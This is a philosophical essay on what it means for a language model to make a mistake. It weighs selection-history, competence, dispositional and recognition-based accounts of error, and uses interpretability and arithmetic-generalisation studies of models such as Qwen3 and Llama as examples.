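A company may also train a model on ratings. The person comparing two answers doesn't ask which text is more common, and training can lower the probability of a common answer because it is false. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) therefore seems wrong about this stage when it holds that models learn to predict tokens, the words and word fragments of their vocabulary, "from start to finish", so that any beliefs they had would concern statistics. Williams counts "Warsaw" as a failure for a model trained this way, and Coelho Mollo and Millière presumably would too. If the model's states represent what people believe, however, "Warsaw" is correct, because nearly everyone still believes it.

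While the model was training, the raters' beliefs and the facts both favoured "Warsaw", so we can't tell from its history whether the function of its states is to match the beliefs or the facts. If Poland had moved its capital to Kraków a month before the ratings and the raters had not heard, they would have marked "Warsaw" above "Kraków", and the training would have strengthened a false answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that the answer is still wrong, because true answers mostly did better over the whole set of ratings, and a state can keep its function however often it fails. But the raters' beliefs fit the ratings better than the facts do, because they also fit the rating of the answer about Poland.

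The best argument for the reading in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* seems to be that the model's weights were shaped by what the raters thought, whether or not it was true, whereas the frog was fed only by actual food, whatever its eyes reported. Training would have rewarded a falsehood that all the raters believed, but not a truth that none of them did. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly observes that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide the text and the ratings, who can easily distort those truths. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, says that a model's selection history borrows its connection with the world from human raters, and adds that theories like Millikan's gained their credibility from their application to animals that selection shaped for feeding and fleeing.

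The argument may prove too much. A child also learns "horse" from adults who approve of what they believe to be right, but nobody thinks her word means "what my parents take to be a horse". The argument also relies on taking a response to mean whatever brought the reward, the same method that led to the conclusion that the kimu's response to a sunrise meant there were no snorfs. One relevant difference between the child and the model is that she eventually tries to feed or ride the horse, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

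Some artificial systems now get this sort of correction. Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post *The Vector Grounding Problem* mentions robots whose training ties perception and movement to success at a task. If training keeps a state because it helps the robot grasp a cup, raters' beliefs need not play any part. The same is true of a model that writes programs and is rewarded when they run. Coelho Mollo and Millière seem right that training can select for facts when the check doesn't depend on human opinion. But for a question such as the capital of Poland, where a person's judgment may be the only check, the case that training selects for people's beliefs is at least as good. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* doesn't treat this as a disaster for the models, arguing that a system can be competent about the world, and even understand, without having states directed at it.

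Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that what the states represent is "partly or fully alien" and corresponds to no human concept. In that case, neither "the capital of Poland" nor "what people believe about Poland" would describe it exactly, and it would be harder to say what would make such a state false.

### A duplicate without a history

If a standard comes from history, something without a history has no standard. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called the Swampman, walks out, greets Davidson's friends and goes home to write philosophy. Davidson held that it doesn't recognise the friends, since it has never met them, and that it means nothing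 by its words.

According to the theory of selected functions, Swampman's heart would not be malfunctioning if it began to fibrillate, because no ancestor's pumping explains why it exists. This consequence is harder to accept, since an ambulance crew would treat his heart exactly as they would have treated Davidson's.

One reply is that this doesn't matter, because defenders of the theory usually offer it as an account of what functions and thoughts are in nature, in the way that chemists explain what water is. People can recognise water without knowing its composition, and something could look and taste like water without being water. Swampman could similarly seem to have thoughts and lack them. The reply is consistent, but it is easier to believe that Swampman has no real memories than that his heart has no function.

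Landau and Keren report that Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), agrees that a new Swampman's states have no settled content, but thinks they acquire it as Swampman acts, gets feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. If Swampman reaches for a cup, misses and adjusts, he soon has a history of his own. Landau and Keren see this as good news for artificial systems because it means that a function need not come from evolution.

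It helps less with a chance duplicate of a finished network. If a computer filled a file with random digits, the odds of its matching a given network with a billion 16-bit weights would be about 1 in 10 to the power of 4.8 billion. A deliberate copy raises no problem for the theory. Its digits are there because training put them in the original, just as a heart is there because earlier hearts pumped. The random file has no such history, and if its owner uses it without further training, as is common with trained networks, its weights never change. It could answer questions for years without the feedback that Shea's Swampman gets from missing the cup.

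A defender could look for selection at another level. The encyclopedia mentions the philosopher Justin Garson's proposal that selection doesn't require copying, only that some things last longer than others because of what they do. If a company generates many files, keeps the ones that answer well and deletes the rest, the remaining files still exist because they answered well. The lucky file would then acquire the function of answering questions the first time the company decided not to delete it. That function is very close to a deployment function, the purpose people use a thing for, and it would again come from what somebody wanted.

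Before that decision, the trained network and the lucky file would both label the same photograph of a fox "cat". On this view, only the trained network has made a mistake, but nobody could tell the two apart by testing them or comparing their weights. Someone who found Kripke's machine that fell from the sky would at least know to look for some trace of where it had been before.

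## The view that error is interference with an underlying competence

On this view, a system errs when it has a rule or skill that would have produced one answer, but something else, such as tiredness or a shortage of memory, makes it produce another. If a system's standard of correctness comes from its abilities in this way, a trained network and a duplicate formed by chance can make the same mistakes, because they have the same abilities despite their different histories.

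The terms "competence" and "performance" come from linguistics. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance is what the speaker does with it in actual situations. Chomsky (1965) wrote that linguistic theory is mainly about an ideal speaker-listener who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by "memory limitations, distractions, shifts of attention and interest, and errors". Suppose a tired speaker says, "The keys to the cabinet is on the table." The grammar she knows requires "are", but the nearby singular noun "cabinet" has led her to say "is". Performance limits can also make a grammatical sentence hard to understand. "The cheese the rat the cat chased ate was stale" is grammatical (the cat chased the rat, the rat ate the cheese, and the cheese was stale), but most people lose track of the nouns before they reach the verbs.

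How often speakers say something therefore doesn't determine whether their grammar allows it. They quite often make a verb agree with a nearby noun instead of its subject, and they hardly ever put a clause inside a clause inside a sentence. Chomsky counts characteristic errors as well as random ones, so even something a speaker says regularly can be a slip. But then we need evidence other than her usual speech that the grammar she knows requires "are". Linguists mostly get it by asking speakers which sentences sound right to them. We can't get such evidence from the box that drops every carry, because we can't ask it whether 52 looks right.

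### Whether "ideal" means "free of error"

Dispositional theories of meaning do the same when they appeal to ideal conditions. Kripke thought this appeal would help only if we already assume that the speaker intends to add. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, describes a related difficulty and credits it to Guardo. A man might answer 125 to 68 + 57 when sober and 115 when drunk, and both answers reflect his dispositions. The theory has to explain why his sober dispositions determine what he means. If the explanation is that he adds correctly when sober, the theory has assumed that the right answer is the sum, which is what it was supposed to explain. Berg points out that the communal view, whatever its flaws, at least provides a test of correctness, namely whether other people agree.

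According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Simon Blackburn suggested that a person who can add small numbers may also be disposed to give the sum of enormous ones, by repeating the same steps. He compared the person to a glass, which would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before anyone could get it there. Boghossian replied that the glass could be physically the same there as it is here, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't give her the potential to be world champion. Boghossian seems to be right about people. The question is easier to settle for networks, because one can often give a network a longer sum without changing its weights and see what it outputs.

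Jared Warren's 2020 theory is the most careful recent attempt to specify the relevant conditions without mentioning correct answers. Warren defines a normal situation as one in which nothing inside or outside a person interferes with their general cognitive functioning. For example, they aren't drunk or exhausted, and the air contains no mind-altering chemicals. A person means addition by "plus" if they would give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, and if the share of other answers approaches zero as they make more attempts.

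"Interferes" could just mean "causes mistakes". Berg raises the case of oxygen, which certainly affects the answers people give. Warren can reply that oxygen doesn't interfere, because human minds evolved and developed in air that contained it. This reply borrows from the historical view, but Warren can give it without claiming that people who have enough oxygen add correctly. We can check whether Warren's conditions hold without knowing any arithmetic, just as we can check the voltage and temperature that Stabler could specify for the box.

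Berg also invents a function that the requirement about vanishing shares fails to rule out. To quadd temporally is to quadd on every attempt whose number is prime and to add on the others. Suppose someone answers 68 + 57 repeatedly and always says 125. Of the first 100 answers, 25 fail to fit temporal quaddition. Of the first million, 78,498 fail to fit, which is less than 8 per cent, and the share keeps falling towards zero. The person therefore meets the requirement for temporal quaddition as well as for addition. Warren could require the share to fall faster, but a sceptic could then replace the primes with a rarer set of numbers.

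Smith, who drops every carry, is a more ordinary problem for the theory. She answers 28 to 19 + 19 even when she is sober, rested and breathing clean air, so Warren's definition, like the simpler dispositional theories, cannot count her answer as a mistake. We could count her habit as interference, but only because it gives her the wrong sum. A theory can therefore define "ideal" conditions without reference to error, but it will then explain a drunk man's slips and leave Smith's settled misconception unexplained. If it also requires ideal conditions to exclude her misconception, the charge of circularity is fair.

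Fodor's own answer to the disjunction problem, the theory of asymmetric dependence, doesn't rely on ideal conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he first published it in 1987 and refined it in 1990. For example, horses cause a certain thought, and so do cows on dark nights. Fodor held that the cows' connection with the thought depends on the horses' connection with it, but not the other way round. If horses didn't cause the thought, cows wouldn't either, because a cow causes it only by being mistaken for a horse. But if the person learned to look for horns and cows stopped causing the thought, horses would still cause it. The thought therefore means "horse", and it is an error when a cow causes it.

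Engineers could try this on copies of a network by retraining one copy until it stopped confusing cows with horses and another until it stopped responding to horses, then checking what else each had lost. But the result would depend on how they did the retraining. If the second copy learned only from daylight photographs, it could stop responding to horses by day but still respond to both horses and cows at night. We could call this the wrong way to break the connection only if we already knew that the connection was with horses. Fodor's theory also helps little with Smith, because her answer of 28 would have to depend on a connection between the question and 38, and she never answers 38.

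### A network that learned to add on a clock

Perhaps we can find a competence by looking at a system's parts instead of its circumstances. A calculator might have a circuit that adds correctly and a flickering display that spoils the result. Neel Nanda and colleagues found something similar in a small neural network in 2023.

Researchers trained a network on addition modulo 113, which is addition on a clock with 113 hours. The training set held about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon answered these correctly but did badly on the rest, so it had apparently just memorised them. Much later in training, it began to get the others right too. This delayed improvement is called "grokking".

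When they examined the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network was in effect adding angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 is 270 degrees round from the top and 5 is 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, so the hand points to 2. The network represented each number by the sines and cosines of such angles at a few different frequencies and combined them using a rule from school trigonometry:

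cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network then favoured the answer at which the waves for the different frequencies peaked together. Removing these frequencies from the calculation left it unable to do the sums.

Kripke's problem about enormous numbers doesn't arise here, because anyone can try all 12,769 sums. The angle method developed gradually while the network was still failing on new sums, and its performance on them improved when further training removed the memorised answers. This is a clear example of interference with a competence, because for part of its training the network contained a method that worked for every pair of numbers, but the memorised material kept that method from showing in its answers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, add that a model's internal complexity typically falls when it shifts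 from memorising to a general method.

Inspection can show that a network has two mechanisms and what each of them does, but not which is interfering with the other. We call the angle method the competence and the memorised answers the interference partly because we know that the researchers gave the network the task of addition modulo 113. The more general method is not always the competence. When a child says "goed", the general rule for the past tense interferes with the memorised word "went", which is correct.

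Language models trained on ordinary text may have no such method for ordinary sums. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) cites a finding by Nikankin and colleagues that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" spread over many neurons, rather than a general algorithm. Suppose that for 27 + 35 one group of neurons favours answers between 55 and 70, and another favours answers that end in 2. Neither group adds, but 62 is the only number that fits both. If the first group drifted towards answers between 45 and 60, the model would output 52. The box gives the same answer because it drops the carry, and nobody could tell from the answer alone which of the two causes had produced it.

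It is unclear whether this model has a competence at addition. None of its parts adds, but together they give correct sums over some range of numbers. People also use a mixture of methods. Most of us remember 7 × 8 but work out 27 + 35. Beckmann and Queloz argue that general mechanisms and rough heuristics coexist in the same language model, and that we should ask which of them handled a given task. If they are right, some of a model's wrong sums could be slips in a general procedure, and others could come from heuristics that don't suit the numbers.

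People have also tried to settle the question from behaviour alone. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg (2025) quote Konstantine Arkoudas, who tested GPT-4 on logic puzzles in 2023. Arkoudas concluded that its errors were not "performance mistakes" of the sort a tired person makes and quickly corrects, because it kept making them when questioned repeatedly. This is suggestive, but interference can also cause persistent errors. A calculator with a stuck key fails every time, even though its adding circuit may work correctly.

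### Sums longer than any in training

Barman and colleagues argue that if a system has the rule for addition, its performance should decline only gradually as the numbers get longer and it runs short of memory and precision. They expect a system that has only picked up regularities from its training examples to fail abruptly once the numbers are longer than the ones it trained on.

To test this, they trained several open language models on 50,000 sums each, with numbers up to a fixed length, and then gave them sums with longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The last figure in each model's name is its approximate number of weights in billions.

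| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Correct at trained lengths | Correct at 1–2 digits more | Correct at 3–4 digits more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with column markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, plain text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

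Barman and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that the models had not acquired the rule. But a sudden collapse can also come from a limit on the length of the numbers a system can handle. A pocket calculator with room for eight digits fails abruptly at the ninth, even though its circuits carry digits correctly. Tanswell and Berg report that, when they were writing, Google's calculator gave 0 for 999,999,999,999,999 minus 999,999,999,999,998. Barman and colleagues concede that their test mixes two abilities, representing a longer number and carrying out the procedure on it.

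The column markers identify the column each digit belongs to but give no information about carrying. They help a lot, but this doesn't show that the plain network could add all along and was only losing its place. A child who does better on squared paper is still the same child, whereas the network with markers was trained separately and has different weights. To find a competence that a network already has, we need to keep its weights fixed and make the task easier to carry out.

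Some of their other experiments come closer. In one, a model reads that Janet's hens lay 16 eggs, and that she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. It has to write the general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses up 53 and 89 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is $3,485. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the right formula for 191 of 214 such problems and then got 181 of those right. When the second problem used 13-digit quantities, it got only 90 right.

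Barman and colleagues treat this as a failure to apply a rule reliably. It looks to me more natural to call it

 a failure of performance. The formula was right, the same model had used such formulas correctly on smaller numbers, and few people could multiply 13-digit numbers in their heads. The experimenters had also switched off the mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

In another experiment, they gave the models a procedure for adding one column at a time and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. The second score is not far below the 48 per cent (0.9 to the power of 7) expected if each column carried the same independent chance of a slip. By Barman and colleagues' criterion, Qwen3-32B therefore looks like an adder that sometimes slips. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B did much worse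 than the same calculation predicts, falling from 82 per cent to 0 when slips alone would have left it with about 25.

In its written steps, however, the model got the carry right only 49.4 per cent of the time, about what guessing would achieve, and the new digit of the answer right only 14.2 per cent of the time. For 55,900 + 40,560, its steps led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across all the lengths tested, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own working. The model presumably got the rest some other way, since the written working could not have produced them. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a system followed the rule it was given, and a system whose working is wrong may still be able to add.

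All these models are small or middling by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do.

### Long puzzles and limited space

A similar dispute broke out in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave puzzles of increasing size to models that reason at length before answering. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. Beyond a certain size the models' accuracy fell to zero, even when the prompt contained the algorithm for solving the puzzle.

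Critics replied that the models had to list every move, and that the longest lists exceeded their output limit. Models could write a short program that prints the moves when asked for that instead. The critics also noticed that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models had lost marks for not solving them.

Asking for a program is a good test of the kind the competence view needs, because it leaves the weights unchanged and the model doesn't have to write out every move. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could remember the program without being able to carry it out. The output limit also can't explain all the failures, since accuracy was already falling at around eight discs, which need only 255 moves.

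The output limit explains even less about the models' errors on long sums. When Barman and colleagues asked for only the answer, Qwen3-32B got just 26 per cent of sums of two 35-digit numbers right, though each answer has at most 36 digits. Writing out the whole procedure takes about 1,900 digits plus labels, and the models had room for 7,168 tokens.

By 2026, stronger models had replaced the ones that Apple tested, and length alone no longer made AI systems fail. AI agents wrote the computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, which has far more lines than any of the disputed puzzles has moves. But they worked with a proof checker that rejected faulty steps, so they could try again. We can't tell from their success whether a single model that gets a long sum wrong has slipped or never had the rule.

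### Trusting a proof without knowing the rule

Tanswell and Berg argue that no amount of reliability could show which rule a model has learned. A model might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it would write 5. Every proof checked so far could fit this rule as well as it fits addition. They claim only that the model's outputs so far cannot exclude such a rule, not that the model follows it.

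Tanswell and Berg acknowledge that the same is true of human mathematicians. They reply that mathematicians share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely diverge in this way and are easily corrected when they do. Models have much less in common with us, and Tanswell and Berg think the models' strange errors already show that the danger is real. They therefore compare a model's proof to the Miller–Rabin test, which can establish with as high a probability as you like that a number is prime, but which mathematicians don't accept as proof.

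They are right that past outputs don't determine which pattern a system is following. It is harder to say how much this should worry anyone, because their examples of strange errors come mostly from 2023 and 2024 models. A network's internals are also evidence. A network that behaved differently on line 1,389 would need something inside it that responded to the line number, just as a quadder needs a part that compares numbers with 57. Researchers could look for such a part in the network that added on a clock, but they can't yet survey all of a large language model in the same way.

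Tanswell and Berg think that having people check each proof instead would work badly, because mathematicians know where other mathematicians tend to go wrong, whereas a model can make a mistake in a routine passage that any competent author would get right. The model's fluent style makes such mistakes easy to miss, and checkers find it harder to stay alert for them as they become rarer.

Boredom doesn't affect a proof checker such as Lean. But Lean can check only proofs written in its own formal language, and Tanswell and Berg object that a model doing the translation may change the theorem, for instance by adding an assumption or making the claim trivial. The verdict "valid" would then apply only to the translation. This is a good reason to read the translated theorem, but a much weaker reason to distrust the proof when people have stated the theorem in the formal language themselves. They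 then have to examine the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, but not the millions of lines that follow. Anyone who suspects the computer can run the check on another one.

If the checker accepts the proof, line 1,389 doesn't rely on 2 + 2 being 5, whatever pattern the model has learned. The checker would accept the same lines from a mathematician, a network or random typing. The standard of correctness is therefore independent of the producer's competence, and an output can fail it even if the producer has none. Tanswell and Berg imagine a random number generator that happens to produce 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14. The sequence fits the rule "add 2", though the generator was not following it. If the next number is 15, the sequence no longer fits the rule, but the generator hasn't malfunctioned, because it had no competence for anything to interfere with.

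## The view that only a system that can recognise mistakes makes them

Some philosophers think that a system must be able to recognise mistakes to make them, and that without this ability it merely produces outputs that fail a standard. A child reciting even numbers might notice that 15 does not belong, but a random number generator cannot. On their view, an adding machine that drops every carry makes no mistakes, whatever its makers wanted, because nothing in it could register that 52 is not the sum of 27 and 35. These philosophers disagree about how much recognition is necessary. Some require the system to have the concept of truth, while others require only that failures make a difference to the system itself.

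### Davidson's coin and the infants' toys

Donald Davidson made one of the strongest demands. He concluded that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief, which is the concept of a state that can be true or false. In his example, a woman believes there is a coin in her pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. To be surprised, and not just startled, she has to compare what she believed with what she found, and so to think that her belief was false. Davidson also argued that the concept of belief requires language. Two people who respond to the same thing and talk about it can distinguish the thing from how it strikes either of them, much as a surveyor needs two positions to work out the distance to a tower. He admitted that he could not prove this was the only way to have the concept.

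The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat, fails to see it swerve and climb a maple, and barks up an oak. Most people would say the dog has made a mistake. Davidson asked whether the dog believes that the cat went up that oak or up the oldest tree in sight, which happens to be the same tree. Nothing the dog does seems to settle which it believes, and Davidson took that as a reason to doubt that it believes either.

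Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, poses a dilemma about what "the concept of belief" means. Psychologists often test for it by asking children where someone with out-of-date information will look for an object. Children usually pass at about four. But two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so if having the concept requires passing the test, Davidson has to deny that they believe what they say. If it requires only the capacity for surprise, infants who cannot speak seem to have it. In Karen Wynn's 1992 experiments, five-month-olds saw two toys go behind a screen, one after the other. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two.

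Davidson could reply that the infants were merely startled. The looking times can't rule this out, since any system that compares a prediction with its input could respond more strongly to a mismatch. But the reply leaves him with little evidence for his claim that creatures without language are never surprised. Roskies also asks why the two observers have to speak, when they could point or act together. She also asks how someone could use another person to discover the outside world without already taking that person to be part of it. These objections seem enough to reject the language requirement, though they don't show that every animal that responds wrongly has a false belief.

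### Commitment, fit and refusing to let a clash stand

Robert Brandom (*Making It Explicit*, 1994) gives most weight to what other people may hold a speaker to. A parrot could learn to squawk "red" at red things as reliably as a person says it. But a person who calls a thing red also commits herself to its being coloured and not green, and listeners can challenge her if she denies either. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, stresses that in this tradition a word's meaning depends on norms for drawing inferences, not on the inferences people are disposed to draw.

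This resembles Kripke's appeal to the community, but Brandom doesn't let the majority decide what is correct. Each listener distinguishes between what a speaker thinks follows from her words and what really follows, and can draw the same distinction for everyone else. A whole town could therefore be wrong about the cow on a dark night. Kripke's sceptic will ask what makes one listener's challenge correct and another's not. Brandom answers that such challenges are themselves governed by norms, as is every further assessment of them. This explains how people apply standards to each other but not how those standards arose.

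Hannah Ginsborg sets a weaker condition in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011). A child who has learned to count in twos says "40" after "38". She may be unable to state the rule, but she takes 40 to fit what she has done so far. A parrot drilled in the same series would have no such sense. For Ginsborg, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to give sums and to take each of them to fit in this way. Toddlers could meet this condition. But Smith, who drops every carry, presumably feels that 28 fits 19 + 19 just as other people feel that 38 does. Her sense of fit may make her able to be right or wrong, but it doesn't determine whether her answer is right.

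John Haugeland's *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998) sets a stricter condition for error. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, discusses his example of a bird that avoids yellow butterflies because most of them are poisonous. If a healthy bird rejects a rare harmless one, Haugeland sees no ground for saying that it mistook the butterfly for a poisonous one, because its response can mean only what normally triggers it, which is yellow. Toribio objects that something has gone wrong even though the bird is working properly, as it has when a person falls because an optical illusion makes twelve steps look like ten. She reserves "cognitive error" for mistakes that a thinker should have avoided. Her example is a logician who knows that London is larger than Paris, learns that Paris is larger than St Louis, and then asserts that St Louis is larger than London.

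To support the distinction, Toribio describes Ngok Keir, a man in Sudan who heard a noise in a field of grain, threw his fish spear at what he took to be a marauding monkey, and killed a woman. The court found him not guilty. Toribio puts his error in the same class as the bird's because neither was to blame. That seems wrong, since being blameless for a mistake is different from being unable to recognise it. Keir could recognise that his belief was false once he saw what he had hit, which as far as we know the bird can never do.

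Haugeland proposes that a system answers to the truth only if it has different ways of checking the same thing, can tell when they conflict, and insists on resolving the conflict, if necessary by giving up the theory. He had complained in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Suppose a chess player finds both of her bishops on white squares, although no pawn has been promoted. She may have misremembered the game, someone may have knocked the board, or there may have been an illegal move, but she can't ignore the conflict if she is still playing chess. When Uranus did not move as they had calculated, astronomers likewise kept working until they found what was wrong.

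This requirement is more useful than Davidson's for judging machines because it describes an observable pattern of behaviour. But many people would often fail to meet it.

### Errors that matter to the system itself

In *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, Bickhard drops the requirements of language and commitment but keeps the idea that an error must be an error for the system. He begins with codes such as Morse, in which three dots can stand for S because somebody already understands S. He argues that codes always get their meaning this way, so they can't explain how anything came to have meaning in the first place.

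Bickhard's alternative is a system that acts towards a goal. For example, a robot that needs to recharge feels its way along a wall and ends up in one of two internal states, A or B. In state A it turns left, and in B it turns right. Turning left in state A amounts to predicting that left is the way to the charger in places like this one. If the prediction is false, the battery keeps draining, and the robot can register the failure without anyone watching. He thinks the system itself must be able to detect the error, because otherwise an observer could be the one deciding that the state is wrong.

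He uses this to criticise connectionism, the approach to the mind that uses neural networks. Training may bring a network's activity into line with categories such as "cat", but only the user or designer knows about the match. This criticism seems fair for a classifier that only outputs labels, such as "cat" for a fox, but it is less clearly true of a modern system that writes a program, runs it, receives an error message and rewrites the program. Like the robot, such a system acts on a prediction and gets feedback when the prediction fails.

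*Error detection is not necessary for representation* argues that a condition like Bickhard's is too strong because it cannot accommodate the representations that explain visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you measure them. The natural explanation is that the visual system represents their lengths wrongly and never detects the error. One could reply that the relevant system is the whole person, who can detect the error with a ruler. But if a ruler may be part of the check, it's hard to say why a chatbot's user with an encyclopedia may not be, and the requirement that a system detect its *own* error then excludes very little.

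### Whether a chatbot's sentences can be false

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi, who denies that meaning implies obligation, and Anders Schoubye argue that a string of words says nothing without intentions behind it. In their example, Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, because she meant the animal. Her intention settles which of the two claims she made. They argue that speakers' intentions also settle whom "she" refers to, what counts as "tall", and even which language's conventions apply.

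Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that language models lack the right intentions, so a model's output is like a sentence-shaped trail that an ant happens to leave in the sand. Readers pretend that a competent speaker produced the output, and so give it "ersatz meaning". On this view, a chatbot's answer can be neither true nor false.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only modest intentions. Sita need not be able to describe hers, provided that a thought about the animal explains why she said "bat". The argument therefore depends partly on how models work, and this part of it is weaker. They object that a model encodes "bat" in the same string of numbers whichever kind of bat is in question. That is true only at the first step. Each later layer of the network mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the numbers for "bat" in a sentence about caves come to differ from those in a sentence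 about cricket. Those later numbers affect what the model outputs, so they might explain its use of "bat" as Sita's thought explains hers.

Another of their arguments doesn't depend on such details. Imagine a community whose texts are identical to ours but whose words mean something very different. A model trained on its texts would end up with the same weights, so the weights can't be sensitive to what the words mean. The premise seems right, but the conclusion resembles Dennett's point about Jones and the schmorses, since Jones could have had the same brain on either planet. Meaning therefore depends on something besides the weights, such as the community that produced the texts, and the model's outputs may or may not have meaning.

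Ordinary machines are also a problem for the argument. A computer at a station may assemble the announcement "The train at platform 4 is for Leeds" without anyone having intended that particular sentence. If the train goes to York, the passengers will say the announcement was false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the designers gave the parts of the announcement their usual meanings. But a company that offers a chatbot to answer questions in English also intends the chatbot's words to have their usual meanings. The chatbot's answers can then be false by its makers' standard, though they may still be indeterminate where nothing in the conversation settles which bat is meant.

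Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater also criticise chatbots harshly, but their view is incompatible with this one. They argue in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar pays attention to the truth in order to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. Frankfurt writes, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that bullshit "need not be false". So the outputs have meanings, and even the true ones are bullshit. When a lawyer in 2023 filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, ChatGPT had, on this view, succeeded at its only task, producing text that looked right. Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore reject the word "hallucination". Macbeth's eyesight normally shows him what is there and fails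 when he sees the dagger, but they think a chatbot never tries to represent the world.

Not caring about the truth can't be the whole complaint, because a thermometer doesn't care about the temperature and nobody calls its readings bullshit. Its readings are informative because they depend on the temperature. A chatbot should likewise be judged by whether its answers depend on the facts, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater say that nothing in the process checks this. That was a fair description of a base model, but it fits less well now that companies train models on problems with checkable answers and let them consult sources before answering.

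### Who answers for the mistake

In 2023 the journal *Nature* and the Committee on Publication Ethics refused to accept language models as authors, saying that they cannot take responsibility for their work. Miller, in *Holding Large Language Models to Account*, replied that a model capable of contributing to science must already meet this condition. Miller argues that contributing requires using language, which means following rules, and that anything that follows a rule can systematically fail to follow it. Miller counts hallucinations as such failures, and says that they are not simply programmers' bugs, since they were produced by training rather than by a programmer. Miller also argues that because journals publish papers by people who have since died, taking responsibility can only require that an author be able *in principle* to learn from mistakes. A model meets this requirement because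 people can always use its mistakes to train it further.

Sambrotta also ties language to responsibility but draws the opposite conclusion. On this view, a speaker must be open to praise and blame to learn the rules of a language. Today's models can't appreciate reward or punishment, so they can't be held to account and don't count as users of language.

Miller's condition seems too weak, since even a single unit learns from its "mistakes" in this sense whenever training moves its output towards a target, true or false. Sambrotta's seems too strong, because Smith's answer of 28 would still be wrong if she didn't care what anyone thought of it, and courts hold companies to account although a company feels nothing when it pays a fine.

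Natarajan, in *Does Content Effect in LLMs Point to Genuine Reasoning?*, uses three conditions from the philosopher Diane Proudfoot. To follow a rule, a system needs a social environment, a history of training by example, reward and punishment, and "normative weight", which means that it gives an answer because the answer is correct. Natarajan allows that language models meet the first two. To show that they fail the third, he imagines a model trained on medieval writings, which would go on putting the earth at the centre of the universe whatever evidence Galileo typed in. (He also has it call the earth flat, though most educated medieval writers thought it was round.)

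Many of Galileo's human readers also refused to change their minds. A model can use evidence in a prompt without any change to its weights, so we should test whether the medieval model would ignore Galileo rather than assume it would. But Natarajan is right to concentrate on the third condition, since the other two are easy to satisfy. We still need to say what it would look like for a machine to give an answer *because it is correct*.

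### What a parity bit detects

Detecting a fault is not enough, as a simple device shows. Computers can store a letter as seven binary digits, or bits. Before sending a letter down a noisy line, the sender adds an eighth, the parity bit, chosen to make the total number of 1s even. The letter A is 1000001, which already has two 1s, so its parity bit is 0. If noise turns the last digit of the letter into a 0, the receiver counts a single 1, which is odd, and signals the sender to resend the letter.

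The receiver has detected an error in its own input and acted to correct it without help from an observer. But the device only detects an odd number of 1s, which people connect with error because they know how the sender chose the eighth bit. If noise flips two digits and turns A into B, which is 1000010, the number of 1s is still even and the letter passes. If noise flips only the parity bit, the receiver rejects a correct A. And if the typist meant A but pressed C, the sender works out the right parity bit for C, so C passes the check.

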